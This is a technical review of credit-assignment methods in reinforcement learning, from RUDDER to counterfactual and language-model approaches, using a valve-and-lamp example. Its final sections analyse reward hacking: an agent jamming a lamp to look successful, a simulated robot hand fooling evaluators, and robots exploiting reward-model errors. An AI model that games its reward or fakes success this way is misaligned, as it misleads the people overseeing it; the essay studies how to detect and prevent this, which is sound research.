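The simplest approach in effect shares each episode's return equally among its steps, without trying to find the important one. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, call this uniform credit. They give each state-action pair the average return of all past episodes that contained it, which requires no extra network. In a 50-by-50 grid, where the only reward came after 150 steps and depended on the agent's distance from the goal, the resulting rewards were sensible along the path to the goal. They stayed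 imprecise in two corners of the grid, but this didn't matter because the agent had no reason to go there.

In the valve example, suppose the state shows at every step whether the valve is open. Opening the valve earns 0.9, as does every later step with it open, and a green lamp earns 1. After skipping, each step before the lamp earns 0.2. An agent trained on these rewards would learn to open the valve, but the reward is spread over every step while the valve is open instead of being moved to the decision. If the state doesn't show the valve after step 1, steps 2 to 9 earn 0.55 either way, and the average gap between opening and skipping falls to a fifth of its proper size.

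Uniform credit doesn't preserve the totals either, so RUDDER's theorem doesn't cover it. To argue that their procedure improves the policy, Gangwani and colleagues compare it with an established search method that repeatedly keeps the best of a group of policies. They describe this as a qualitative analysis.

Randomized return decomposition, which the first section described, fits the return from a random sample of $K$ of the $T$ steps. Its purpose was to save computation, but it also affects where the reward lands. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* proves that sampling adds a penalty to the ordinary least-squares loss, equal on average to

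$$T^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(\hat r) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right) ,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$ is the variance of the rewards within an episode. The penalty favours smooth rewards. With $K = T$ it disappears and leaves ordinary least squares, while with $K = 1$ the best solution is uniform credit, divided by the length of the episode.

One can work out what this does to the valve. Suppose again that the state always shows whether the valve is open, including at step 10. Ordinary least squares then leaves the split between valve and lamp undetermined, but any $K$ below 10 settles it. Each of the first nine steps earns 0.09 if the agent opened the valve and 0.02 if it skipped, whatever the value of $K$. Only the reward for the lamp depends on $K$, and it determines the totals:

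| Episode | Actual return | Fitted total, $K=1$ | Fitted total, $K=5$ | Fitted total, $K=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened, green | 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| opened, dark | 0 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| skipped, green | 1 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| skipped, dark | 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Each total is a weighted average of the actual return and the expected return after that decision, with weight $K/10$ on the actual return. A small $K$ gives most of the credit to the decision and ignores luck, while a large $K$ makes the total follow the actual return. In both cases the reward for the decision arrives in ten equal parts, so some of the delay remains.

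The paper uses the penalty because there are far fewer episode scores than steps, so some solutions fit the scores perfectly and still give the agent no useful guidance. It reports that the penalty is crucial to the method's performance. However, the penalty favors smoothness regardless of what caused the score. It helps with the valve because an open valve stays open, but it would help much less with a decision that leaves no lasting trace in the state.

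Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, object that rewards at neighbouring steps are often related. In the simulated robot task Hopper, the correlation between one step's reward and the next is 0.92, though in Reacher it is only 0.01. Their model predicts a range of plausible rewards for each step, with a mean and a spread. To score a step, it subtracts the predicted rewards of all the other steps from the return and checks how well the remainder fits that step's range. If the spread is fixed at 1 and no noise is added, the method reduces to ordinary least squares, because every step then has the same error, which is the error in the episode's total. That error can't be used to tell which step deserves the credit.

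Zhang and colleagues developed a causal version, which, according to *Latent Reward* (2024), focuses on extracting the parts of the state that are related to the reward. This should help exclude features such as the colour of a box. But if people grade episodes by the lamp, the lamp is the part of the state most closely related to the reward, so a method that correctly finds what the reward depends on will keep it. *Latent Reward* itself uses a language model's knowledge of the task to define several measures of performance, then works out the reward from them.

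### Showing the model how the episode ended

In *TAR²*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) deliberately give their model information about the future, which RUDDER hides from its network. They study teams of agents that receive one reward at the end of an episode, such as players in a simulated football game. Their model divides the reward among the time steps and then among the agents. For each step, it receives what the agent has observed and done so far, plus the final observation and action of the episode. They convert the model's outputs into shares that add up to 1, and each agent's reward for a step is its share of the team's return.

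The argument for giving the model the final observation and action is that a pass that led to a goal deserves more credit than the same pass in a failed attack, and without them, the model has to average over the two cases. When Kapoor and colleagues removed those inputs, learning became much worse and less stable. With those inputs, the method earned more reward than four other ways of dividing the return in all six football and combat tasks they tried.

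But in the valve example, a model that knows the lamp's final colour could give a tenth of the reward to every step of a green episode and nothing to any step of a dark one. It would match every total exactly without using the valve. Given the final state, the decision adds no information about the reward, and this now holds at every step instead of only at the last one. A good fit to the totals is therefore no evidence that the shares are right. The removal experiment shows that the ending helps the team learn, but that could be because it makes the totals easier to fit.

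The shares also make the decision's credit depend on luck. Since they are never negative, opening the valve gets no credit when the lamp fails to light, and skipping it gets some credit when the lamp lights anyway. RUDDER gives opening the valve 0.35 whether or not the lamp lights.

Kapoor and colleagues present a proof, based on potential shaping, that their rewards leave the best policies unchanged. The standard theorem covers potentials that depend on the current state, but these rewards depend on how the episode ends. The agents' shares add up to the team's return, which preserves the team's total, but an individual agent might still increase its own share without increasing that total.

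### Importance taken from a world model

All of these methods start from a numerical return, which people don't provide when they only compare clips. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* adapts the idea to comparisons. It trains a world model, in this case a transformer that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. The transformer gives each earlier step an attention weight when it makes a prediction, and the method uses these weights as a measure of how important each step was.

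The reward model still fits the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. An additional loss pulls the reward for each step towards

$$\alpha_t \, \hat G ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the step's attention weight and $\hat G$ is the total that the reward model currently predicts for the clip. The comparisons determine which clip should have the higher total, and the world model suggests how to divide it. The comparisons are indispensable, since a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy the additional loss perfectly. When the researchers made that loss dominate, the agent learned nothing.

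When a program made the comparisons, agents trained with the new method reached an average normalised success rate of 0.66 on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE, the method it builds on. On simulated walking tasks, the normalised returns were 0.59 for the new method and 0.48 for PEBBLE. On a window-opening task, the new method did better with a fifth of the comparisons wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong. Dividing the predicted total equally among the steps gave results about as good as PEBBLE's, so the attention weights seem to contribute to the gain. Another way of making the reward model sensitive to how the environment behaves also helped, though less, so part of the gain came from that sensitivity.

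Whether the weights concentrate on the decision depends on what the world model has to predict. If a clip ends at step 9, the next state contains the lamp, and the only useful evidence about the lamp is the valve. Attention should then go to step 1, unless every later frame also shows the open valve. If the clip ends with the lamp already green, the lamp itself is the best evidence that it will still be green in the next frame, so the method would shift the reward towards the visible consequence.

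The weights also can't be negative, so in a clip with a positive total, every step gets a positive target, including any mistakes. The paper points out a different limitation: the steps that are important in a world model may not be the ones that matter to the person judging.

### Testing what an action controls

A forecast depends on everything that helps predict the return. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) tries to identify the decision separately, by testing what the agent's actions change. The test task comes from an example in the RUDDER paper. A watchmaker sees the brand of a watch and decides whether to repair it. The repair costs money immediately, and the sale brings in money 50 steps later, minus delivery costs that depend partly on chance. Repairing is worthwhile for two of the four brands.

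The program counts how often each part of the state changes under each action. If the difference between actions is too large to be chance, it marks that part as controlled by the agent. It then finds the moments when a controlled part can change and records the average return for each choice at those moments, separately for each brand. In all 20 runs, it correctly found that the agent controls only whether the watch is repaired.

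Selvakumar counted how many episodes each method needed before 95 per cent of the last 750 decisions were right:

| Method | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal test | 1,532 | 1,196 | 7,757 |
| RUDDER | 3,327 | 1,603 | 10,936 |

The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Nineteen of the 20 runs with the causal test finished between 1,196 and 1,221 episodes, and one took 7,757. The narrow range is largely due to the program's settings. The program had to try both choices at least 60 times for each brand, which takes at least 480 episodes, and success is then measured over the previous 750. The comparison also used Selvakumar's own small version of RUDDER, with 16 units in its LSTM. The result shows that a causal test can beat a learned forecast when the state has five clearly separated parts, the agent has two actions and a single decision matters. A designer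 who knew that much could have written down the answer directly, so the result is little evidence of how the test would perform on larger problems.

The test would work well on the valve. The valve's position changes only if the agent opens it, while the lamp changes at step 10 whatever the agent does at that step, so the program would pick out the valve and find average returns of 0.9 and 0.2. But it would treat the green film the same way, because the agent controls the film and episodes with the film end with a green lamp. The test only identifies what the agent can change, so if the return is misleading, the agent will still be rewarded for the wrong change.

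Selvakumar also tried the idea on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a language model completes tasks by operating simulated apps. The causal test is impractical there because the agent reads text instead of a state with fixed parts, so the method counts any action that changes something in an app as a possible decision. It then compares the text that the app returned after each such action with the text of the final observation, and gives the most credit to the actions whose text is most similar. Similarity to the ending is a doubtful guide to the decision, because visible consequences also resemble the ending. An action that caused the outcome may produce similar text, but so may an action that only displays the result, such as opening a page that lists a completed order, if the rule counts it as a change.

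Success rose from 35.4 to 45.8 per cent, which is a rise from 17 to 22 of the 48 attempts in the last round of training. Each method was run only once. Success on the easiest tasks fell from 58.3 to 50.0 per cent, and neither agent solved any of the hardest ones. Selvakumar reasonably presents the trial as a demonstration, not as confirmation.

### Late forecasts, luck and false causes

RUDDER can reward a decision only once its network has learned that the decision matters. Suppose a half-trained network raises its forecast from 0.55 to just 0.65 when the agent opens the valve. Opening it then earns 0.10, and the remaining 0.25 arrives on average with the lamp. The agent should still open the valve, but it would have to learn this mostly from a delayed reward, the problem RUDDER was meant to solve. Early forecasts are also the hardest to learn, because so much can still happen. In the Atari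 experiments, the network trained on stretches of 512 steps, with errors carried back through at most 128 steps at a time. This makes it hard for the network to connect a result with a decision whose only trace lies further back. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduce the effect of these errors by giving the new rewards less weight when the network's final forecasts are poor.

Even with perfect forecasts, the effect of luck is still credited to the consequence. Two episodes in which the agent opened the valve are identical until step 10, so a method that doesn't look ahead must give them the same reward up to then. If one ends with a return of 1 and the other with 0, a method that also preserves every total must assign the whole difference to the lamp. It will therefore sometimes subtract 0.9 at a step where the agent did nothing wrong. These rewards cancel out on average, but they add noise.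 Removing them would mean giving up the exact totals, as randomized return decomposition partly does.

An action can also change the forecast because it is correlated with the outcome, even if it doesn't cause it. Suppose the water main sometimes fails, and the agent, which can see this on a gauge, has learned to ring a bell when it happens. If the network receives the bell but not the gauge, its forecast drops to zero when the bell rings, and ringing earns a large penalty although it has no effect on the water. An agent that counts the whole return doesn't learn to avoid the bell, because if it stays silent it loses the same amount when the lamp stays dark. But RUDDER is fastest when the agent relies on the immediate reward alone, and such an agent would learn to stop ringing. Giving the network the gauge reading would fix this case, since the forecast would then fall before the agent touched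 the bell. If nobody knows what the network is missing, one would have to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, as counterfactual methods try to do.

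## Can counterfactual methods tell a cause from a mere sign?

A counterfactual method gives an action no credit if the lamp would have turned green without it. RUDDER does not make this comparison, and other harmless actions besides ringing the bell can also change its forecast.

### Noticing that the circuit is live

Suppose that at step 4 of the valve example the agent can look at a panel that shows whether the lamp circuit is live. The circuit is live exactly when water is flowing. The agent looks in half of all episodes, regardless of what it did with the valve, and looking changes nothing.

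A good forecast still changes when the agent sees the circuit. If the agent skipped the valve and then sees a live circuit, the forecast jumps from 0.2 to 1, and RUDDER gives that step a reward of 0.8. If the circuit is dead, the reward is −0.2. Dead circuits are four times as common after skipping, so the two rewards cancel on average and the agent doesn't learn to look. But in the episode with the live circuit, RUDDER credits the step where the agent noticed it.

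A predictor that adds up separate contributions does worse. Suppose a linear model predicts the return from whether the agent opened the valve, saw a live circuit or saw a dead one. The least-squares fit assigns 0.47 to opening the valve, 0.30 to seeing a live circuit and −0.37 to seeing a dead one. Opening the valve raises the chance of water by 0.7, but its single weight has to cover both episodes in which opening is the only clue and episodes in which the panel makes it redundant. The fitted weight is a compromise, and the rest of the credit goes to the panel. After opening the valve, looking at the panel then earns 0.23 on average, so an agent trained on these numbers would give up as much as 0.23 in reward to look at a panel that has no effect on the water.

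The lamp would have turned green without the look, so the right credit for looking is zero.

### Working back from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment starts from an outcome and estimates how likely it is that the agent had taken a given action. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, write $\pi(a|x)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $x$, and $h_k(a|x,y)$ for the probability that it took $a$, given that the agent reached state $y$ after $k$ steps. The advantage is then

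$$A(x,a) = r(x,a) - r^\pi(x) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \Big(\frac{h_k(a|x,X_k)}{\pi(a|x)} - 1\Big)\gamma^k R_k\Big],$$

where $X_k$ and $R_k$ are the state and reward $k$ steps later. The first two terms compare the action's immediate reward with the policy's average. In the sum, a later reward counts for an action only if the state that came with it makes the action more or less likely in hindsight.

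Suppose the final state shows only the lamp. The agent opened the valve in 82 per cent of green-lamp episodes, compared with 50 per cent of all episodes. The ratio is 1.64, so opening the valve gets a credit of 0.64 in each green-lamp episode. The lamp is green in 55 per cent of episodes, so the average credit is 0.35, which is the correct advantage. The agent looked at the panel just as often in green-lamp episodes as in others, so the ratio for looking is 1 and its credit is zero in every episode, not just on average.

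The formula can distinguish a cause from a mere correlation because the agent chooses partly at random. Among episodes that look the same to the agent at step 1, whether it opens the valve is random, so its experience amounts to an experiment. This requires $x$ to include everything that influences the choice, such as the gauge in the bell example. Given the gauge reading, the agent was certain to ring the bell, so the ratio is 1 and the formula assigns no blame to ringing it.

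Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks, with 100 runs each. In one task, the first choice determines whether the last state gives a reward or a penalty, and the states in between look identical and add random rewards. Their method performed better under this noise than standard methods. A second version, which conditions on the episode's total return instead of a later state, did about as well as the standard method, because it also had to model the noise.

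### Separating skill from luck

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a girl who plays football badly but wins because a teammate she has never met turns out to be excellent. A standard algorithm would reinforce everything she did. If she accounts for the teammate's skill afterwards, the win is no surprise, and she learns little from it about her own play.

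Their method subtracts from the return $G_t$ a baseline that may use information from later in the episode, $\Phi_t$:

$$G_t - V(X_t, \Phi_t).$$

Suppose an inspection after each episode shows which of three situations held. Water would have flowed whatever the agent did in 20 per cent of episodes, only with the valve open in 70 per cent, and not at all in 10 per cent. If the agent opens the valve half the time, the baselines for these situations are 1, 0.5 and 0. Opening the valve therefore gets a credit of 0.5 in the second situation and zero in the other two, which again averages 0.35.

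The method requires that $\Phi_t$ contain no information about the action once the state is known. Mesnard and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the updates are correct on average and the credit is no noisier than with an ordinary baseline. If $\Phi_t$ included the colour of the lamp, the baseline would always equal the outcome, so every action would get zero credit and the agent would learn nothing. The method therefore has to exclude the lamp's colour, even though it is the observation that best predicts the return.

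To enforce the condition, they train a second network to predict the action from $\Phi_t$ and penalise the first network whenever this prediction is better than the policy's own probabilities. In a simple test with noisy rewards, weakening the penalty sharply reduced performance. When the rewards had almost no noise, the method did worse than a standard one even with the full penalty, because some information about the action still leaked through and the method attributed part of the agent's own success to chance.

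### Adding up past states

Synthetic returns come from Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*. They fit the reward at each step with

$$r_t \approx g(s_t)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} c(s_k) + b(s_t),$$

where $b$ is the part that the current state explains, $c$ is the contribution of each earlier state, and $g$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that determines when the past matters. The agent then receives $\alpha\,c(s_t) + \beta\,r_t$ as its reward, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set by the engineers, so it gets paid on reaching a promising state without waiting for the result.

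The formula assumes that past states contribute to only one later state. It also treats a regression weight as a contribution. If each state shows only what happens at that step, this is the additive model from the panel example, and it would reward the agent for looking. A different problem arises if the state at step 10 shows the lamp's colour, because $b$ alone can then explain the reward and $c$ can be zero for the valve. This is screening off again, and the method is safe from it only when the final state doesn't reveal the result.

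In the tests, it did not. In one test, the agent walks along a chain of states for 10 steps and gets a reward at the end if it visited a particular trigger state on the way. Random behaviour reaches that state in 0.8 per cent of episodes. Raposo and colleagues stopped ordinary learning from carrying any value back across the last step, so the standard agent could not learn the task. With synthetic returns, the agent solved it reliably, and $c$ spiked at the trigger state.

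In another test, the agent catches falling balls with a paddle and gets all its points at the end of 20 attempts. With synthetic returns, it caught all 20 after 60 million steps. Without them, it averaged 13 after 200 million. $c$ spiked at the catches. A catch is a visible consequence of moving the paddle, but it comes so soon after the movement that ordinary learning can credit the movement.

An observation can deserve credit too. If the agent could still open a second valve at step 6, seeing a dead circuit would be useful. Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, propose crediting an observation by how much it improves later decisions, instead of by how well it predicts reward. Seeing the panel would then earn credit only if the agent could act on it. They also warn that adding synthetic returns to the ordinary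 reward could count the same reward twice. They have not yet tested their algorithm.

### Why COCOA ignores most of the final state

The credit for the valve came out well under hindsight credit assignment because the final state showed only the lamp. Suppose it also shows whether the valve handle is open. The agent's choice is then certain in hindsight, and the credit for opening changes:

| Episode | Share of episodes | Credit for opening, given lamp and handle | Credit for opening, given the reward only |
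|---|---|---|---|
| opened, green | 45% | +1 | +0.64 |
| opened, dark | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| skipped, green | 10% | −1 | +0.64 |
| skipped, dark | 40% | 0 | 0 |

Both columns average 0.35, but the first has about four times the variance. If the final state also recorded whether the agent had looked at the panel, looking would get +1 in every green episode where the agent looked and −1 in every green episode where it didn't.

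Meulemans, Schug and colleagues prove in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, hindsight credit assignment becomes the same as REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that credits each action with all the reward that follows it. This matters in practice because an agent needs a detailed state to act well, and almost every past action leaves some trace in a detailed state. Hindsight credit assignment then measures how much an action contributed to reaching that exact state, although the agent could have earned the same reward in many slightly different ones.

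Their alternative is counterfactual contribution analysis, or COCOA, which measures the contribution to a *rewarding outcome* $u'$:

$$w(s,a,u') = \frac{p(a \mid s, u')}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1 .$$

The outcome $u'$ can be the size of the reward or a learned description of the object that gave it. The description helps when two different objects, say a green lamp and a full tank, give the same reward, since the size of the reward can't distinguish the actions that lead to each. The estimates are correct on average as long as $u'$ contains everything that predicts the reward. Meulemans and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that the estimates are less noisy when $u'$ contains less additional information, so using the reward alone gives the least noise.

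### Keys, doors and apples

The standard test for these methods has the same structure as the valve example. In Mesnard and colleagues' version, the agent can pick up a key in the first room, with no reward for doing so. In the second room, it can collect ten apples, each with an immediate reward. In the third, it can open a door for a reward of 1, but only if it has the key. The apples are a distraction because they account for most of the return and are unrelated to the key.

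When every apple was worth 1, counterfactual credit assignment and a standard actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a value estimate together, both solved the task perfectly. Both versions of hindsight credit assignment struggled with the door and even with the apples. In the harder version, all the apples in an episode are worth either 1 or 10, so an agent that picks every apple gets 10 or 100 points depending on luck, while opening the door is worth only 1. The actor-critic agent needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80 per cent of the time. Counterfactual credit assignment learned to open it quickly and consistently. When Meulemans and colleagues instead increased the distance between key and door, COCOA kept performing well, but hindsight credit assignment and the standard methods got worse.

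COCOA has its own weakness, which *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) shows with a task about carrying an umbrella. Only the choice at the first of 50 steps matters. The reward at the last step is 0.02 if that choice was right and −0.02 if it was wrong, while the reward at every other step is −0.08 or 0.12 at random. COCOA learned slowly even with the exact hindsight probabilities, because it applies them only to later rewards. It credits the reward at the same step in full to the action just taken, and on the first step that reward is random.

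Ramesh and colleagues apply the hindsight ratio to the immediate reward as well. In a test with a single choice between two actions, this cut the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11. But the hindsight probabilities change whenever the policy does, so the network has to learn them from recent episodes alone. The researchers still prefer ordinary actor-critic methods when informative feedback follows soon after the action.

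### Replaying the episode with other actions

Changing one action at a time can miss a cause. Suppose either of two valves is enough for the water to flow, and the agent opens both. If it had skipped only one, the lamp would still be green, so neither valve gets credit, although skipping both would have left the lamp dark. *MemCredit* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that browse the web with stored notes. When two notes contain the same necessary fact, removing either alone may have no effect.

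Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, solve it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. Here the players are the $T$ actions of an episode. Let $f(Z)$ be the actual return minus the return after replacing the actions in the set $Z$ with fresh choices from a baseline policy. The credit for action $t$ is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big],$$

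which is the average effect of replacing that action over every order in which one could replace them all. If the replacement is always to skip, each of the two valves gets half the credit.

To find $f(Z)$, the method replays the episode in a simulator. As long as the state and action match the original, it reuses the original outcome, including any chance events. Once they differ, it samples new chance events. In the original valve example, with the agent's own policy as the baseline, opening the valve gets a credit of 0.40 if the lamp turns green and −0.10 if it doesn't. Skipping gets 0.05 if the lamp turns green and −0.45 if it doesn't. Looking at the panel gets zero in every episode. Li and colleagues prove that replacing the rewards with these credits leaves the best policy unchanged.

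In the main test by Li and colleagues, the agent chooses at the first of 100 steps between a branch where its last action determines the reward and one where a coin toss does. Without noise, several older methods did as well as the new one or better, but the new method succeeded most often when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to rewards of at most about 1. In a second test, the agent has to choose correctly up to 25 times in a row, while a shortcut at every step immediately offers about half the final reward. All methods started with one recorded success. Only the new method still worked when the chain reached 15 choices, but it needed a special replay of important episodes and got worse on the longest chains.

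The credit each step receives depends on the baseline behaviour used for comparison. In a small grid where the agent needs a key to unlock a door, a random baseline spread the credit almost evenly over all 13 steps, because a random agent would probably get any of them wrong. When the baseline was an agent that already walks towards the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, and the credit went to getting the key and opening the door. Neither result is wrong, but anyone using one to identify the decision that mattered has to know which baseline produced it. The replays also require extra simulation. The shortcut test used 16 replays for every real episode, and the method lost its advantage once the researchers counted the replayed steps.

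### Explanations from a language model

A simulator that can replay an episode is rare outside games. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a substitute. The model reads what happened and lists the earlier events that explain each outcome, with a weight for each event. The paper's "explanatory world model" then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights, without changing the total. It can repeat this step to move reward to the still earlier events that explain them.

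The new method was tested in Crafter, a game in which the player gathers materials to make tools, with all rewards for tools and materials delayed to the end. In three plotted episodes, a return of 4 came from collecting wood, making a wooden sword and reaching stone. The first round of explanations moved the reward to those three achievements. Only the second round gave any reward to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had made some of those achievements possible. In episodes of up to 1,000 steps, agents using the new method scored about twice as much as agents using the method from *Latent Reward*, while a standard agent barely learned. In a game about combining items, agents using the new method performed nearly as well as an agent whose explanations came from the true recipes.

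This shows that a language model's general knowledge can replace much trial and error. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are causal, because the model estimates which events plausibly contributed, and nobody reruns the episode without them. In a test on video recommendations, Corcoll and colleagues compared six ways of asking for an explanation. Asking for broad, stable preferences worked best for distinguishing liked videos from skipped ones. It did better than asking whether the outcome would be less expected without the event. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cautions that such scores depend on the model that produces them, and that knowing the outcome doesn't by itself separate luck from contribution.

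### What the data have to contain

Hindsight methods need an agent that sometimes takes a different action. If the agent opens the valve in 99 per cent of episodes, it skips the valve in only about one green episode in 450, and the method has to estimate the credit for skipping from those few. If the agent never skips the valve, the method has no data for that estimate. A simulator or a person who can intervene solves this problem by forcing the other action.

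Even unlimited variation can't fully determine what would have happened in a single episode if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the lamp turns green with probability 0.9 when the agent opens the valve and 0.2 when it doesn't. In an episode where the agent opened the valve and the lamp turned green, the probability that it would have turned green anyway could be anything from 11 to 22 per cent, because nobody observes the same episode with both choices. Narrowing the range requires a causal model. Li and colleagues, for example, assume that luck after one action is independent of luck after another, which makes the probability 20 per cent. An agent can learn without narrowing the range, since all the possible values imply the same average effect, but explaining why a particular episode went well does require narrowing it.

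None of these methods checks whether the reward is right. Most only change how the agent learns from a given reward or where in the episode that reward falls. One exception is a streaming service trial in which Corcoll and colleagues rewarded a recommendation by the number of later events that the language model traced back to it, so a mistaken explanation changes what the system learns to pursue. The other methods share RUDDER's problem with the green film. The lamp would not have looked green without the film, so the film gets full credit.

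## When does rewarding consequences lead an agent to pursue appearances?

Suppose the agent in the valve example can also jam the lamp at step 1, instead of opening the valve or skipping it. A jammed lamp always shows green, but water flows with probability 0.2, as it does whenever the valve stays shut. The table compares a reward of 1 for a green lamp with a reward of 1 for water.

| Choice at step 1 | Average reward for the lamp | Average reward for water |
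|---|---|---|
| opens the valve | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| skips it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| jams the lamp | 1.0 | 0.2 |

An agent trained on the lamp reward will learn to jam the lamp, and water will flow in a fifth of its episodes instead of nine-tenths. It can learn this without any concept of deception, by trying all three actions and repeating the one that earns the most reward. As with the green film, nobody could discover the problem from records of earlier episodes.

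### Moving the reward leaves the incentive in place

Return decomposition doesn't help here if it preserves totals. Let $G(\tau)$ be the total lamp reward of trajectory $\tau$, and $P^\pi(\tau)$ the probability of that trajectory under policy $\pi$. On average the policy earns

$$J(\pi) = \sum_\tau P^\pi(\tau)\, G(\tau).$$

Now divide the reward among the steps in some other way, so that step $t$ pays $r'_t(\tau)$ and every trajectory keeps its total. The new average is

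$$J'(\pi) = \sum_\tau P^\pi(\tau) \sum_t r'_t(\tau) = \sum_\tau P^\pi(\tau)\, G(\tau) = J(\pi).$$

The probabilities depend on the policy and its environment, not on when the reward arrives. Every policy therefore earns exactly what it earned before, and if jamming was the best choice, it still is. This is why return-equivalent rewards have the same best policies. Changing when the reward arrives safely preserves those policies if the totals are right, but it doesn't correct totals that are wrong.

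For example, suppose an agent picks each of the three actions a third of the time. RUDDER's forecast starts at 0.7, so jamming earns 0.3 at step 1, opening earns 0.2 and skipping loses 0.5. Jamming still beats opening by 0.1, but the agent now finds this out immediately instead of nine steps later. Discounting doesn't change the choice either, since the agent waits just as long for the lamp whether it jams the lamp or opens the valve.

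A repair therefore has to change the totals of some episodes. If open-valve episodes keep their average of 0.9, the average for jammed episodes has to fall from 1 to below 0.9.

### Conditions for harm

Rewarding an agent when the lamp is green does harm if the agent can make the lamp turn green without water and the feedback doesn't correct the reward when this happens.

An unreliable lamp leads the agent to pursue appearances only when the agent can influence the lamp's errors. If the lamp is wrong 5 per cent of the time whatever the agent does, it turns green in 86 per cent of episodes after opening and 23 per cent after skipping, so opening is still better. The reward for an empty corner that Michaud and colleagues found did no harm in TwoGoals because only the agent's arrival on a block could hide that block.

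Jamming also has to be worth the effort. Opening already works nine times in ten, so jamming gains only 0.1 more, and a penalty larger than that would deter the agent. If opening worked only three times in ten, jamming would gain 0.7. The incentive to pursue appearances is therefore greatest in tasks where honest effort often fails.

Feedback can remove the incentive if it reaches the right episodes. Suppose the person inspects the pipe in a random fraction $q$ of episodes and marks those by the water, and marks the rest by the lamp. Jamming is then worth $1 - 0.8q$ on average, while opening is still worth 0.9. Inspecting more than one episode in eight makes opening the better choice, if the reward model can detect the jamming. If the reward model receives only the lamp's colour, inspection doesn't help, because a higher reward for green makes jamming best, a higher reward for dark makes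 skipping best, and equal rewards leave the agent indifferent.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out how much protection an agent gets from staying close to familiar behaviour. They use a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy reward correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call their correlation $r$. Liu and colleagues prove that the true reward then improves by at least

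$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2},$$

where $\tilde R$ is the scaled proxy and $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. The guarantee covers only agents that never do anything the reference policy never does.

If the reference policy never jams the lamp, the correlation between lamp and water is perfect. The second term vanishes, and for agents that don't jam, every gain in green lamps is an equal gain in water. Suppose instead that the reference policy jams the lamp in 1 per cent of episodes and otherwise opens or skips equally often. The correlation is still 0.98. By the formula, with each episode treated as a single draw, always opening the valve will raise the chance of water by at least 28 percentage points, while always jamming could lower it by up to 44. The real changes are a rise of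 35 points and a fall of 35. An agent trained to maximise the guaranteed gain would therefore prefer to open the valve. In five test environments, this kind of training gave better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Engineers must choose a value for $r$, though, even though they can't observe the true reward.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known real case, from Christiano and colleagues' work on comparisons. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object. Evaluators approved because this looked like a grasp on screen. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

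OpenAI describes this case in a single anecdote with a short animation and gives no figures for how often it happened, but the case meets all the conditions for harm. From that one camera angle, a hand in front of the object looked like a hand around it, and reaching in front was presumably easier than grasping. People gave feedback throughout training, but they all saw the same misleading picture. The fix improved what they saw, rather than collecting more of their judgements or dividing them differently among the steps.

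Robot engineers now often replace the evaluator with a model that scores how well the robot followed an instruction, based on camera images. These models make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave five out of five for putting a toy monkey on a towel when the last frame showed the monkey held above the towel. It gave two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward for a nut-assembly task rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

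Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, found that robots trained on scores from GPT-5 or Gemini-3-Pro quickly learned to exploit the models' perceptual errors. Their own reward model describes what has changed since the previous frame before it estimates progress. Its training data included failed attempts and video clips played backwards, so it had examples of progress being undone. Robots that started from random behaviour and learned from its scores alone succeeded on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with fewer than ten for robots trained with the rival models. A reward model that perceives more accurately is therefore harder to exploit, though it still rewards visible progress.

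### Frozen reward models in Atari games

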